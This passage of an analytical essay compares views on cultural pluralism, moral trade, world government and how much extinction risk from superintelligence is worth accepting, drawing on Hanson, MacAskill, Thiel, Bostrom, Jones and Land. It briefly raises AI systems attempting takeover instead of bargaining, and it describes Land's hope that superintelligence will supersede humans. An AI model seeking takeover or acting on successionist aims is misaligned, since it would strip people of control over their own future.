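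Hanson thinks theorists can say little about gardens, which depend on the details of the people in them, and that too many people already compete to design the world. He finds walls more promising, because communities with very different gardens may want similar walls. He suggests paying for results. If Middle Town needs a doctor from Lower Town, it can offer 5 coins for treating a patient and 50 more if the patient is well a year later, without having to judge the doctor's training or approve of the doctor's morals. A doctor who cures four patients out of five would earn an average of 45 coins per patient, while a quack who cures one in ten would earn 10 and probably stay away.

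Such a wall lets a community use the skills of strangers without becoming like them. But a contract controls what the town pays for and has little effect on the ideas that come with it. The doctor talks to patients, and a farmer's son who carries the doctor's bag may decide to study medicine in Lower Town.

### Why deep differences are rare

Hanson is much more pessimistic about gardens. In *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, he replies to Buterin's proposal for tribes that experiment with culture. He separates shallow features of a culture, such as food and clothes, from deep ones, such as attitudes to family, fertility, death, war and democracy. Each feature varies easily only between groups above a certain size, and that size is usually larger for deep features. One family can change its diet, but it can't easily change the age at which its children marry, because they need partners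 from other families.

Some customs also benefit people only when a whole community adopts them together. Suppose a family in Lower Town stops work for one day a week. It loses 10 coins of income and gains rest worth 3, so it soon gives up. If the whole town stops on the same day, each family still loses 10 but gains 3 from the rest and 12 from having its friends free at the same time. The custom is then worth keeping, but families who tried it one at a time would never discover that.

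Cultural experiments are also hard to learn from. When a town adopts a new law or machine, people can often see what else stayed the same and which change had which effect. Hanson thinks this is far harder with a culture, and that cultures have therefore improved mainly because some survived and others didn't. For him, a serious experiment would be what he calls a cult, a group that adopts a whole package of deep features and is insular enough to keep its children for generations. Two months in Montenegro is too short to meet that standard.

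Hanson believes that several centuries of easier talk, travel and trade have left the world with far too few distinct cultures and too few attempts to start new ones. He thinks even a hundred times as many projects like Buterin's would not be enough. He has more hope for experiments with government, which might produce a system competent enough to repair cultural evolution, but considers this a long shot. He expects that our civilisation will decline and that the descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), will replace it.

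A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose an insular town starts with 1,000 people, each couple raises six children, and a third of the children leave. The town then doubles every generation. The society around it starts with a million people, but its couples raise only 1.5 children each, so it shrinks by a quarter per generation, apart from the people who join it from the town. After nine generations, the town has 512,000 people and the rest of society has about 485,000. But if two-thirds of the town's children left, the town would not grow, so the outcome depends on the share of children who stay as much as on the birth rate.

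Birth rates seldom stay the same for nine generations. Hanson also gives no count of cultures to support his claim about how many the world has lost. He judges cultures largely by whether they help people survive and reproduce, but a pluralist can value a childless monastery that lasts by attracting adults. More cults would also harm some people. A reader of Hanson's post who wanted to encourage new religions conceded that most would be neutral or harmful, and mentioned Peoples Temple. More than 900 people died at that group's settlement in Guyana in 1978.

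An insular group also needs a government that leaves it alone. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of polygamy, once a defining practice of the Mormon Church. Under intense pressure from the United States government, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890. Although outsiders forced the change, most Mormons today sincerely disapprove of the practice. But British pressure also led many countries to abolish slavery, so a pluralist need not regret every difference that disappears under outside pressure.

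### Four possible outcomes

Ramsahoye turns Hanson's garden and wall into two scales. Cultural integrity measures how well a community keeps its way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Permeability measures how easily people and ideas cross its border. The extremes of the two scales give four outcomes for the world as a whole:

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
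| **Communities keep their cultures** | *Meta-dystopian enclosure:* many ways of life, but nobody can leave and no ideas get in | *Meta-utopian uplift:* many ways of life, with people and ideas moving between them |
| **Communities lose their cultures** | *Cultural collapse:* isolated communities that have forgotten what they wanted to protect | *Monocultural takeover:* one way of life everywhere |

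Ramsahoye hopes for uplift and regards the other three as existential risks to culture. Today's world falls well short of uplift, because most people can't freely move to another country and existing states own nearly all the land where anyone could start a new society.

One way of life could displace all others even without conquest. A superpower might impose its language and values, and later generations would hold those values sincerely. A set of ideas could also spread without anybody planning it, just because it spreads easily. Or everyone might freely adopt the same good way of life. Ramsahoye counts even this as a loss, because humanity would miss other good ways of life, including some that nobody has yet tried. It would be hard to convince people living in such a world of this, since none of them would want what is missing.

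### Middle Town builds a shield

A community that fears takeover will try to shut out foreign influence. Suppose companies in Lower Town start using AI to make entertainment that fits each listener perfectly. They mean no harm, but half of Middle Town's young people stop coming to prayers. The elders install a filter to block it. To work, the filter also has to block letters from former members who praise the entertainment, and soon it blocks anything that makes life in Lower Town sound attractive. Visitors still bring recordings, so the elders close the town to visitors. Members who travel come home with new ideas, so the elders restrict travel. Finally, they forbid the young to leave, because each departure encourages others to follow.

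The elders only wanted to protect the town, but a girl who doubts her faith now never meets anyone who shares her doubts and cannot leave to look for them. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of Ramsahoye's article, calls this the symmetry problem. Protecting a community from a takeover also tends to trap its members, silence dissent and keep out moral ideas that might improve it, while opening the community so that people can leave also exposes it to the takeover.

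Competition can have the same effect even if nobody decides to trap people. If outside persuasion becomes strong enough, open towns lose their members to the dominant culture, and eventually only closed towns keep their own culture. Barriers to leaving might even become unnecessary. Ramsahoye imagines states that use AI to shape their members' minds so that nobody wants to leave. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests that some strict believers might seal off their sources of information, or alter themselves so that they never consider another view.

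### Can a barrier be selective?

Aggarwal concludes that a stable middle way exists only if a community can block some influences without blocking them all, and he leaves open whether it can. Filters make mistakes. Suppose Middle Town receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 100 are manipulative. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the manipulative messages and blocks 10 per cent of the 900 honest ones will block 90 of each kind. A stricter filter might catch 99 manipulative messages but also block 360 honest ones. The elders have little reason to correct these mistakes, since many of the honest messages will criticise them.

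A town can restrict departures, arrivals and incoming messages to different degrees, so the problem is less severe than it looks when permeability is treated as a single scale. Middle Town could refuse visitors and still let its own people leave. It could also let each adult decide whether to use the filter. A woman who wants to read a letter from her sister in Lower Town could then do so, although her neighbours might shun her for it. The filter would be better aimed at manipulation that hides its purpose than at open argument, but somebody would have to tell the two apart.

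The Amish show that a partly selective barrier to outside influence can last. They refuse many modern technologies but trade with their neighbours, and their young people decide as adults whether to be baptised, which most choose to do. Their freedom to refuse baptism is limited, because most leave school at about fourteen and their relatives belong to the church. The barrier has so far only had to withstand cars, radio and television, and an AI that could draw on each teenager's private worries would be a much harder test.

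An outside body could check that people were still free to leave Middle Town, as UniGov's embassies were supposed to do. Ramsahoye wants a democratic world federation to protect free movement, contain cultures that try to spread everywhere, and intervene without violence where a regime traps its people. AI representatives of each culture could negotiate in a kind of parliament. If defences against persuasion failed, however, Ramsahoye thinks the federation would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. These could include a church in Lower Town that hopes to convert the whole valley through sermons alone. A federation that could eliminate a culture for persuading too many people would threaten cultural variety more than most churches do.

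### Destination or stage?

Even if communities could stay both open and different, some people would not want them to stay different forever. Ramsahoye calls a world where every community is decent but none ever learns from the others "perpetual pluralism", and considers it a lesser moral catastrophe. On this view, variety is useful because it helps people find out which ways of life are better.

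Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. Utopians aim for a particular society, which their descendants have usually found horrible. Fixing urgent problems one at a time avoids that mistake, but MacAskill thinks it provides no way to decide which problem matters most when many arrive together. A viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

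He also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, which only one possible future in ten thousand would surpass. A society with a 60 per cent chance of this outcome and a 40 per cent chance of a worthless one would qualify. It would not qualify if the other outcome were as bad as the best feasible one was good, because its expected value would then be only 20 per cent of the guaranteed outcome's.

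MacAskill lists Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago as possible viatopias. In his own similar idea, the best societies win out over time because people freely choose them, which makes pluralism a temporary stage. But people also choose societies because they are comfortable, rich or addictive, so the winners may not be the best. The farmers of Middle Town may also object to having their town treated as an experiment that will probably fail.

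MacAskill is developing another theory that gives variety a more permanent place. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises this "saturation view", which holds that diversity has value in itself and that each further copy of the same kind of life adds less. On this view, the best future would contain a rich variety of experiences. However, a single ruler could arrange that variety, so the theory supports variety in how people live more than it supports self-government. It also limits how much extra suffering of a familiar kind can matter, so a hundred cruel communities of the same sort might count as little worse than one.

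### Why agreement is unlikely

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) explains why he cares so much about the quality of the future. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving humanity would achieve 10 per cent of what it could. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the future ideal if humanity survives would add 80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, but admits that improving the future may be much harder than protecting it.

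Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everybody will eventually agree on what is best. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and more of it could move their views further apart, just as two people who set out from the same place may be much further apart after a hundred miles than after ten metres. If there is a moral truth, it may seem so strange that people who learn it will not act on it, and if there is none, people have little reason to end up agreeing. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but many people would choose advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians do.

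### A moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in compromise. In a moral trade, people with different values make an exchange that each side thinks improves the world. Suppose humanity can reach 999 distant star systems. The Earth group cares mainly about life on Earth, which it values at 99 points out of 100, with 1 point for everything else. The Star group wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. It values Earth and each star system equally, so it gives Earth 0.1 points and the star systems 99.9 points in total.

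If the groups have equal power and divide everything in half, each gets 50 points. They do much better if the Earth group gives up its half of the stars and the Star group gives up its half of Earth:

| Arrangement | Earth group | Star group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power, no trade | 50 | 50 |
| Star group has a tenth of the power, no trade | 90 | 10 |
| Full trade in either case | 99 | 99.9 |

Even the weaker Star group in the second row has enough to make the trade. It offers a tenth of Earth, which the Earth group values at 9.9 points, in return for nine-tenths of the stars, which the Earth group values at 0.9. Neither side has to convert the other or prove itself right. Fin Moorhouse suggests in a *Better Futures* discussion thread that a compromise may also be possible between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who would welcome radically different successors.

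Trade is much less useful to people who want the same things for different purposes. Two sects that each want the only temple in Middle Town for their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer the tanners. Similarly, if two groups want all the stars but have different ideas of happiness, each can fill half the stars with its own kind of life and get 50 points out of 100. If some mixed kind of life were 80 per cent as good on both views, they could fill every star system with it and get 80 points each. A mixture must be more than half as good on both views to be better than dividing the stars, and MacAskill guesses that mixtures usually won't be.

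Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a deal that works even then, if people share some minor goal. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a private project a thousand times as much as a shared one, such as creating flourishing new civilisations. A person who uses their galaxy for the private project gets 1,000 points. If everyone uses their galaxy for the shared project, each person gets one point per galaxy, or a million points. But anyone who breaks the agreement gains 999 points, because they lose one from the shared project and get 1,000 from their own. If everyone reasons this way, the shared project gets nothing.

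Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely, so that more people can gain from such deals, but that governance should not be very fragmented. Governments have usually paid for public goods by taxing people, and millions of independent communities would have nobody to tax them. This favours a common authority over Patchwork, but the argument depends on what people want. If people always spent a fixed share of their wealth on shared goals, as they roughly seem to do today, better coordination would not lead them to spend more.

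### Threats and conquest

A bargain also depends on what each side could get without it. The trade gives the Star group 99.9 points. Seizing everything would give it 100, and a failed attempt might leave it with nothing, so it does better to keep the bargain only if an attack has more than one chance in a thousand of failing. The Earth group could lose most of its gains long before the odds became that lopsided. If the Star group would win a war 99 times out of 100, the Earth group could expect only 1 point from fighting, and might accept a reserve on 5 per cent of the planet, worth about 5 points, instead of the whole of it. The trade itself could create such an imbalance, since a group with 999 star systems may soon outgrow a group with one planet. The Earth group would need lasting guarantees before giving up its share.

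A group that values resources in proportion to their quantity is an especially dangerous neighbour, because it is as happy with a 50% chance of getting everything as with a guaranteed half, while a more cautious group would take the half. Wiblin reports that MacAskill wants developers to train AI systems to be cautious, so that they would rather make a deal than try to take over. Similarly, MacAskill thinks people in rich democracies seldom rebel because they have a lot to lose.

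Threats can spoil a bargain even if nobody can win a war. Lower Town once considered paying Upper Town 125 coins a year to stop tanning. If it did, a man who has never tanned a hide might then announce a second tannery. The tannery would earn him only 10 coins but kill fish worth 150, so he would expect Lower Town to pay him too. Paying him is an ordinary trade if he would have built the tannery anyway, but it is extortion if he plans it only to be paid, and Lower Town can't easily tell whether he is bluffing. Wiblin raised the same problem in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that if people concerned about animals pay factory farms to close, someone could threaten to open the worst farm imaginable. MacAskill called extortion his biggest worry about a world with widely distributed power.

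People sometimes carry out threats to show that they are serious, and the harm could be enormous. Suppose a future society uses 99 per cent of its resources to create good things and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If suffering counts a hundred times as heavily as the same amount of happiness, the 1 per cent outweighs the rest. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* therefore warns that such a future could be "worse than nothing". Decent people are less willing to make threats, so they may lose most of what they have to those who do.

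Surrogate goals might limit the damage. Lower Town could instruct its negotiating AI to care as much about a certain pile of banknotes as about the fish. An extortioner would then do just as well by threatening to burn the notes, and if it carried out the threat, the fish would survive. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes experiments with this idea in invented conflicts such as trade wars. Even if the idea works, the extortioner may still get what it demands.

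A law against threats would help more, but it would require a court that both sides accepted, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure the system would be stable. A majority could also use the law to forbid what a minority values most. For example, many rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, and someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters might say these countries have banned some of the best things money can buy. If a Star group could settle the galaxy but was forbidden to create the kind of life it valued, it would have gained little from its trade.

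### Cruel communities and captured agreement

Critics of permanent pluralism worry most about people who cannot bargain. A treaty that protected every community's customs would also protect those of a town that mutilates its daughters. Ramsahoye cites the British East India Company's ban on sati, the Hindu practice of burning widows, as an example of outside influence ending a local cruelty. Indian reformers such as Ram Mohan Roy had also campaigned against it. They could draw on ideas from abroad as well as Hindu scripture, and would have had a harder time in a sealed community.

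Some victims cannot campaign for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much past progress came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future designers could make conscious machines that never complained about servitude. If an order left each community to decide how to treat such beings, there might never be anything inside a cruel community to force it to change.

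People who fear convergence can reply that past agreement has often come from power rather than truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves note that if Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, today's values might be much more authoritarian, and people would probably see that as progress. A single ruler who promised to reflect carefully before choosing humanity's future would be no safer because, in MacAskill's view, people who win absolute power tend to be unusually ruthless, and nobody around them dares to disagree.

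He and the philosopher Toby Ord once promoted a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Proposals for its length ranged from centuries to millions of years. Ord wanted to keep binding international rules to a minimum. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson answers that this could not be enough, because many small choices about technology, family and work add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. To prevent them all, he argues, a world government would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than to prevent nuclear war. He thinks people would grow used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that limits on physical progress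 could weaken people's ability to reason and to make moral progress.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one possible viatopia, and thinks it might not take long with superintelligent help. A shorter reflection would need less policing, but people would depend more on the AI systems that did the reasoning, and therefore on whoever trained them.

His remedy for capture is to settle the procedure in advance and leave the outcome open. He admires the American Constitutional Convention, where delegates spent the summer of 1787 agreeing on rules that allowed for free debate and later change. But enslaved people, who had the most to lose from those rules, had no part in writing them. The constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it took a civil war to end slavery.

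Moral trade raises a similar difficulty. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts, which would reassure the Earth group that the Star group will never come back for its planet. But an unbreakable contract also binds people not yet born, and if the values behind it turned out to be wrong, it would lock them in. MacAskill's suggestions for keeping options open include explicitly temporary commitments. If the treaty on the stars expired after fifty years, the next generation could correct a bad bargain, but the stronger side could also wait for it to end.

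## Three arguments for accepting a risk of extinction

Treaties that expire, shields with several owners and vaccines that take a month to make leave some chance that humanity will die out. A world government or a long halt to the most dangerous research might reduce that chance, but some people would rather accept the risk. Peter Thiel thinks a world state would be worse. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones calculate how much risk would be worth taking for longer and richer lives. Successionists believe that AI or other successors could replace humans without loss, or even with a gain.

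These arguments can lead to different choices. If a world government were the safest builder of superintelligence, Bostrom's calculation would support letting it go ahead, while Thiel would still fear the government. A successionist might not mind who built the machines, as long as the machines deserved to take over.

### Thiel's fear of a world state

Thiel states his view in biblical terms, but readers can follow the argument without believing the theology. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world shortly before it ends, and Armageddon is the last battle. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel said the Antichrist could be a person, an ideology or a system, and linked all three to a single world state. He uses Armageddon to cover nuclear war, pandemics and runaway AI.

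A world state would have no rival to check it, and its subjects could not flee because, in Thiel's words, "there would be no outside left". A Californian who dislikes high taxes can move to Texas, but the subjects of a world state would have to pay whatever taxes it set. Thiel compares their position to East Germany "with no escape".

Thiel also explains how such a state could come about. In the early 1900s, Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson each imagined an Antichrist who won over the world with hypnotic speeches, which Thiel considers a plot hole. Since 1945, people have had good reason to fear weapons that could destroy everything, so a tyrant could now take power by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and promising peace and safety. Thiel finds the same promise in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He says a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere"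 to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI.

Thiel thinks AI could go wrong even under a world government, so people might give up their freedom to a tyranny and still suffer a catastrophe. He also doesn't want countries to halt technology on their own. If the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, and he expects politics would become nastier and more autocratic. He concedes that some technologies are dangerous but thinks it "even more dangerous not to do them".

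Thiel worries about both outcomes and hopes for a third way. He does not find extinction acceptable in itself, but he says that if people had to rank the two, they should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". He likes the phrase "Antichrist or Armageddon" because both options sound terrible, whereas the old slogan "one world or none" makes a world state sound like the only sane choice. His third way is vague. Countries would keep trading but remain separate, and they would send negotiators who distrust free trade, because people who believe in it don't bother with a treaty's details.

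In four lectures in 2025, Thiel was harsher about his opponents. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes him as saying that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Bostrom "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. He also described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system" that already exists. He thinks the United States is both the country most able to hold back a world state and the one most likely to become it. He refused to give a "systematic formula" for resisting and told his listeners to think for themselves.

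*The Pope and the Antichrist*, a 2026 essay in First Things by Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe, turns from governments to ideas. It discusses Hans Küng, a Catholic theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic so that nations could live in peace. Thiel and Wolfe liken this programme to that of Solovyov's Antichrist, whose best-selling book offers something to everybody. They think Pope Benedict XVI saw the likeness too, and they write of the "totalitarian peace and safety" that will come before the end. A pluralist may share some of this unease, since Ramsahoye also fears a world in which everyone sincerely holds the same values. But people who agree through discussion can later change their minds, which the subjects of a world state might not be able to do.

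### How bad tyranny would have to be

Thiel gives no probabilities, but we can use invented ones to see what his ranking depends on. Suppose a free order of many states has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction and a 5 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. A world state cuts the risk of extinction to 2 per cent but has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. In both cases, humanity otherwise survives in freedom.

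Let free survival be worth 1, extinction 0 and life under tyranny *v*. The free order is then worth 0.85 + 0.05*v*, and the world state 0.68 + 0.30*v*. The free order is better only if *v* is below 0.68, which means that life under tyranny is worth less than 68 per cent of free survival. In general, the threshold is

1 − (extra risk of extinction) / (risk of tyranny avoided)

which here is 1 − 8/25. Most people would probably rate life under a permanent world tyranny well below 68 per cent, so on these figures Thiel wins easily. Other figures, just as invented, give very different answers:

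| Free order: extinction, tyranny | World state: extinction, tyranny | The free order is better if life under tyranny is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5% | 2%, 30% | less than 68% of free survival |
| 20%, 5% | 2%, 30% | less than 28% of free survival |
| 30%, 5% | 2%, 30% | less than nothing |
| 10%, 5% | 2%, 10% | less than nothing |
| 10%, 5% | 10%, 30% | less than free survival, however slightly |

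In the third row, the free order is very dangerous, and in the fourth, the world state has good safeguards. In both cases, Thiel could prefer the free order only if he thought tyranny was worse than extinction. The last row fits his suspicion that a world state would not prevent the catastrophe.

It also matters how long a tyranny lasts. Suppose lives under it were worth 20 per cent of free ones, but it fell after a tenth of humanity's future had passed. The future would then be worth 92 per cent of free survival, and on the original figures the world state would be the better choice. Bostrom has warned that a bad singleton might last for ever, but Thiel and Wolfe quote a line from Kant in which the Antichrist reigns only briefly. Thiel also told his Hoover interviewer that human choices matter a lot, but that God will work everything out in the end, however badly people choose. Someone who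 doesn't believe this has to treat extinction as final.

### Objections to Thiel

Thiel's inference from neglect is weak. If few people worry about a danger, one more person working on it may do a lot of good, but the neglect doesn't make the danger more likely or worse. People may also ignore the world state because it seems remote, since the great powers show little interest in merging.

Thiel also moves quickly from limited international rules to a state that controls everything. His interviewer raised the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule's view that a large government could leave each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel replied that the top level would still have to handle nuclear weapons and the climate, and would therefore hold too much of the power. But the judges in West Basin limited how much water everyone pumped without running the towns. Whether AI could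 be limited in a similar way depends on what inspectors would need to watch. If they only had to watch a few chip factories and large data centres, they could leave most of life alone. If anyone could build a dangerous AI on a laptop, Thiel would be right that they would have to monitor keystrokes.

Others doubt his motives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data analysis to governments, and the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that its tools could serve the Antichrist. An argument can be sound even if it suits the person who makes it. Lichtenberg's better point is that someone who believes regulators are helping the Antichrist will hardly discuss with them whether a particular rule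 is well designed. Thiel's essay with Wolfe never mentions regulators of AI, but his lectures connect them to the Antichrist.

Thiel's argument supports a plural world, since it requires at least one independent power outside any state. It offers much less support for self-government by small communities, because two or three hostile empires would be enough to prevent a world state, even if Middle Town and everyone else inside them had no freedom. Thiel's praise for Cold War anti-communism, under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff", suggests that he would tolerate a good deal of wrongdoing by the empire he thought was on the right side.

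### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare the rapid development of AI to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents sometimes make. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die before long. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

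He deliberately counts only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Suppose they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year, and the average life would last another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everybody as soon as it arrives. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

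More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. The launch is worth the risk, by this measure, if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live and on how much they care about the distant future:

| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking |
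|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% |
| 60 years, same quality | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, same quality, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |

Discounting makes such a difference because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they hardly count.

### How long to wait

The patient could also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom assumes that researchers reduce the risk by a fixed share each year, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the wait that gives living people the most expected years is

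*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no wait at all if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and no discounting, the formula gives these answers:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | about 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | about 4 years | 3% |

The rule behind the formula is to keep waiting while another year would reduce the risk by more than the expected loss from deaths during that year. Suppose the risk is 19 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. One more year would cut it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, each losing an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about 2 per cent. If safety research makes hardly any progress, waiting barely reduces the risk, so under the formula it is better to launch at once even at a risk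 of 50 per cent. People who want to slow AI down usually think that slow progress on safety is a reason to wait longer.

Other assumptions change the answer less. If each extra year of life is worth less to people the more years they already have, a longer wait becomes better. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since many of them are old, ill or poor and cannot wait long. A cure for ageing that did not need superintelligence would allow a much longer delay.

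Bostrom also expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Bostrom, whom Thiel had named as a legionnaire of the Antichrist the year before, also lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could do harm. For example, the system needed to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism.

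### What a richer world is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) bases its argument on economic growth. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a share *g* and has a chance *δ* of killing everyone. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is *v*. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and official estimates of what Americans will pay for safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. If *g* is 10 per cent and *δ* is 1 per cent, another year of AI brings a gain of 10 per cent of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6 per cent (1 per cent of 6), so it is worth the risk.

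As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they have more to lose. They should stop using the AI at a level of consumption *c*\* where

*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*

With these numbers, that happens when *v* reaches 10. How soon depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If *γ* is 2 or more, no amount of consumption can improve life beyond a fixed limit.

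| *γ* | Years of AI use at *δ* = 1% | Consumption grows | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use at *δ* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | none |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | none |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | none |

A person who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction when the yearly danger is 1 per cent should thus accept none when it is 2 per cent. Nobody can measure the danger nearly that precisely, and Jones says he made both values up. The upper limit on a life's score matters even more, because with *γ* at 2 an average American's life already scores 6 out of a possible 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

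Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a *γ* above 1, because most estimates of it from individual attitudes to risk are above 1. But they warn that such models use one number for both how people like to spread consumption over their lives and how willing humanity is to risk extinction. There is no obvious reason these should be the same. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to include the growth that would happen without AI, which weakens the case for taking the risk. If incomes would grow by 2 per cent a year anyway, AI that raised growth to 10 per cent would add only 8 percentage points.

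Jones would accept much more risk if AI cured diseases and lengthened lives. People would then gain years of life, which extinction would take away, and this gain would not be limited in the way the benefits of wealth are. On this point he is close to Bostrom. Jones, an economist, would accept a 4 per cent risk of extinction, and Bostrom, a philosopher, would accept far more, but they disagree mostly about whether AI will defeat ageing.

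### Whose lives the calculations count

Some critics reject the whole exercise. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The calculations leave out a great deal, including everyone not yet born. If humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, a year's delay would lose a millionth of that future, but cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10,000 years. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole, and he has left that side of the question for later work. Life expectancy also does not capture how much many living people would hate to see humanity end, quite apart from their own deaths.

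An average also doesn't show who lives and who dies. If superintelligence killed 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people had before. Hardly anyone would call this an improvement, but by the simple formula it would be one.

Concern for living people can equally justify spending heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American officials value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death should be worth 100,000 dollars to a person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spending might not remove much of the risk, but Jones still finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income every year would be worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tried. The average across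 his simulations was over 8 per cent. People who accept the risk for the sake of the living therefore have a strong reason to pay to reduce it first.

Even among the living, different people should choose differently. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of only 2.5. At a danger of 2 per cent a year, that person would lose 5 per cent of a year's consumption and gain 10 per cent, so they would want to go on. The average American would lose 12 per cent and want to stop. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Each town could make its own choice if the danger stopped at its borders, but a launch exposes everyone on Earth to the same danger.

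Bostrom's and Jones's calculations do not depend on pluralism. A dictator could make the same calculations as a federation, and might find it easier to act on the result. But the number of powers in the world still affects the risk. Bostrom would like the leading developer to use its lead for a pause, which would end when a rival caught up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. Many competing developers would therefore find it hard to slow down at the stage where he thinks slowing down helps most.

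### Nick Land and the end of the human

The British philosopher Nick Land goes much further than accepting a risk of extinction. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay in the magazine Aeon, describes his early work as an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". All people die, and Land believes that none of their values will outlast them. He thinks they still imagine that reality revolves around them, and he wants to break this habit. In the late 1980s he hoped that a revolution against capitalism would break it. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do so better, because competition kept producing new technology and would probably lead to a superintelligence that made human minds look small and accidental.

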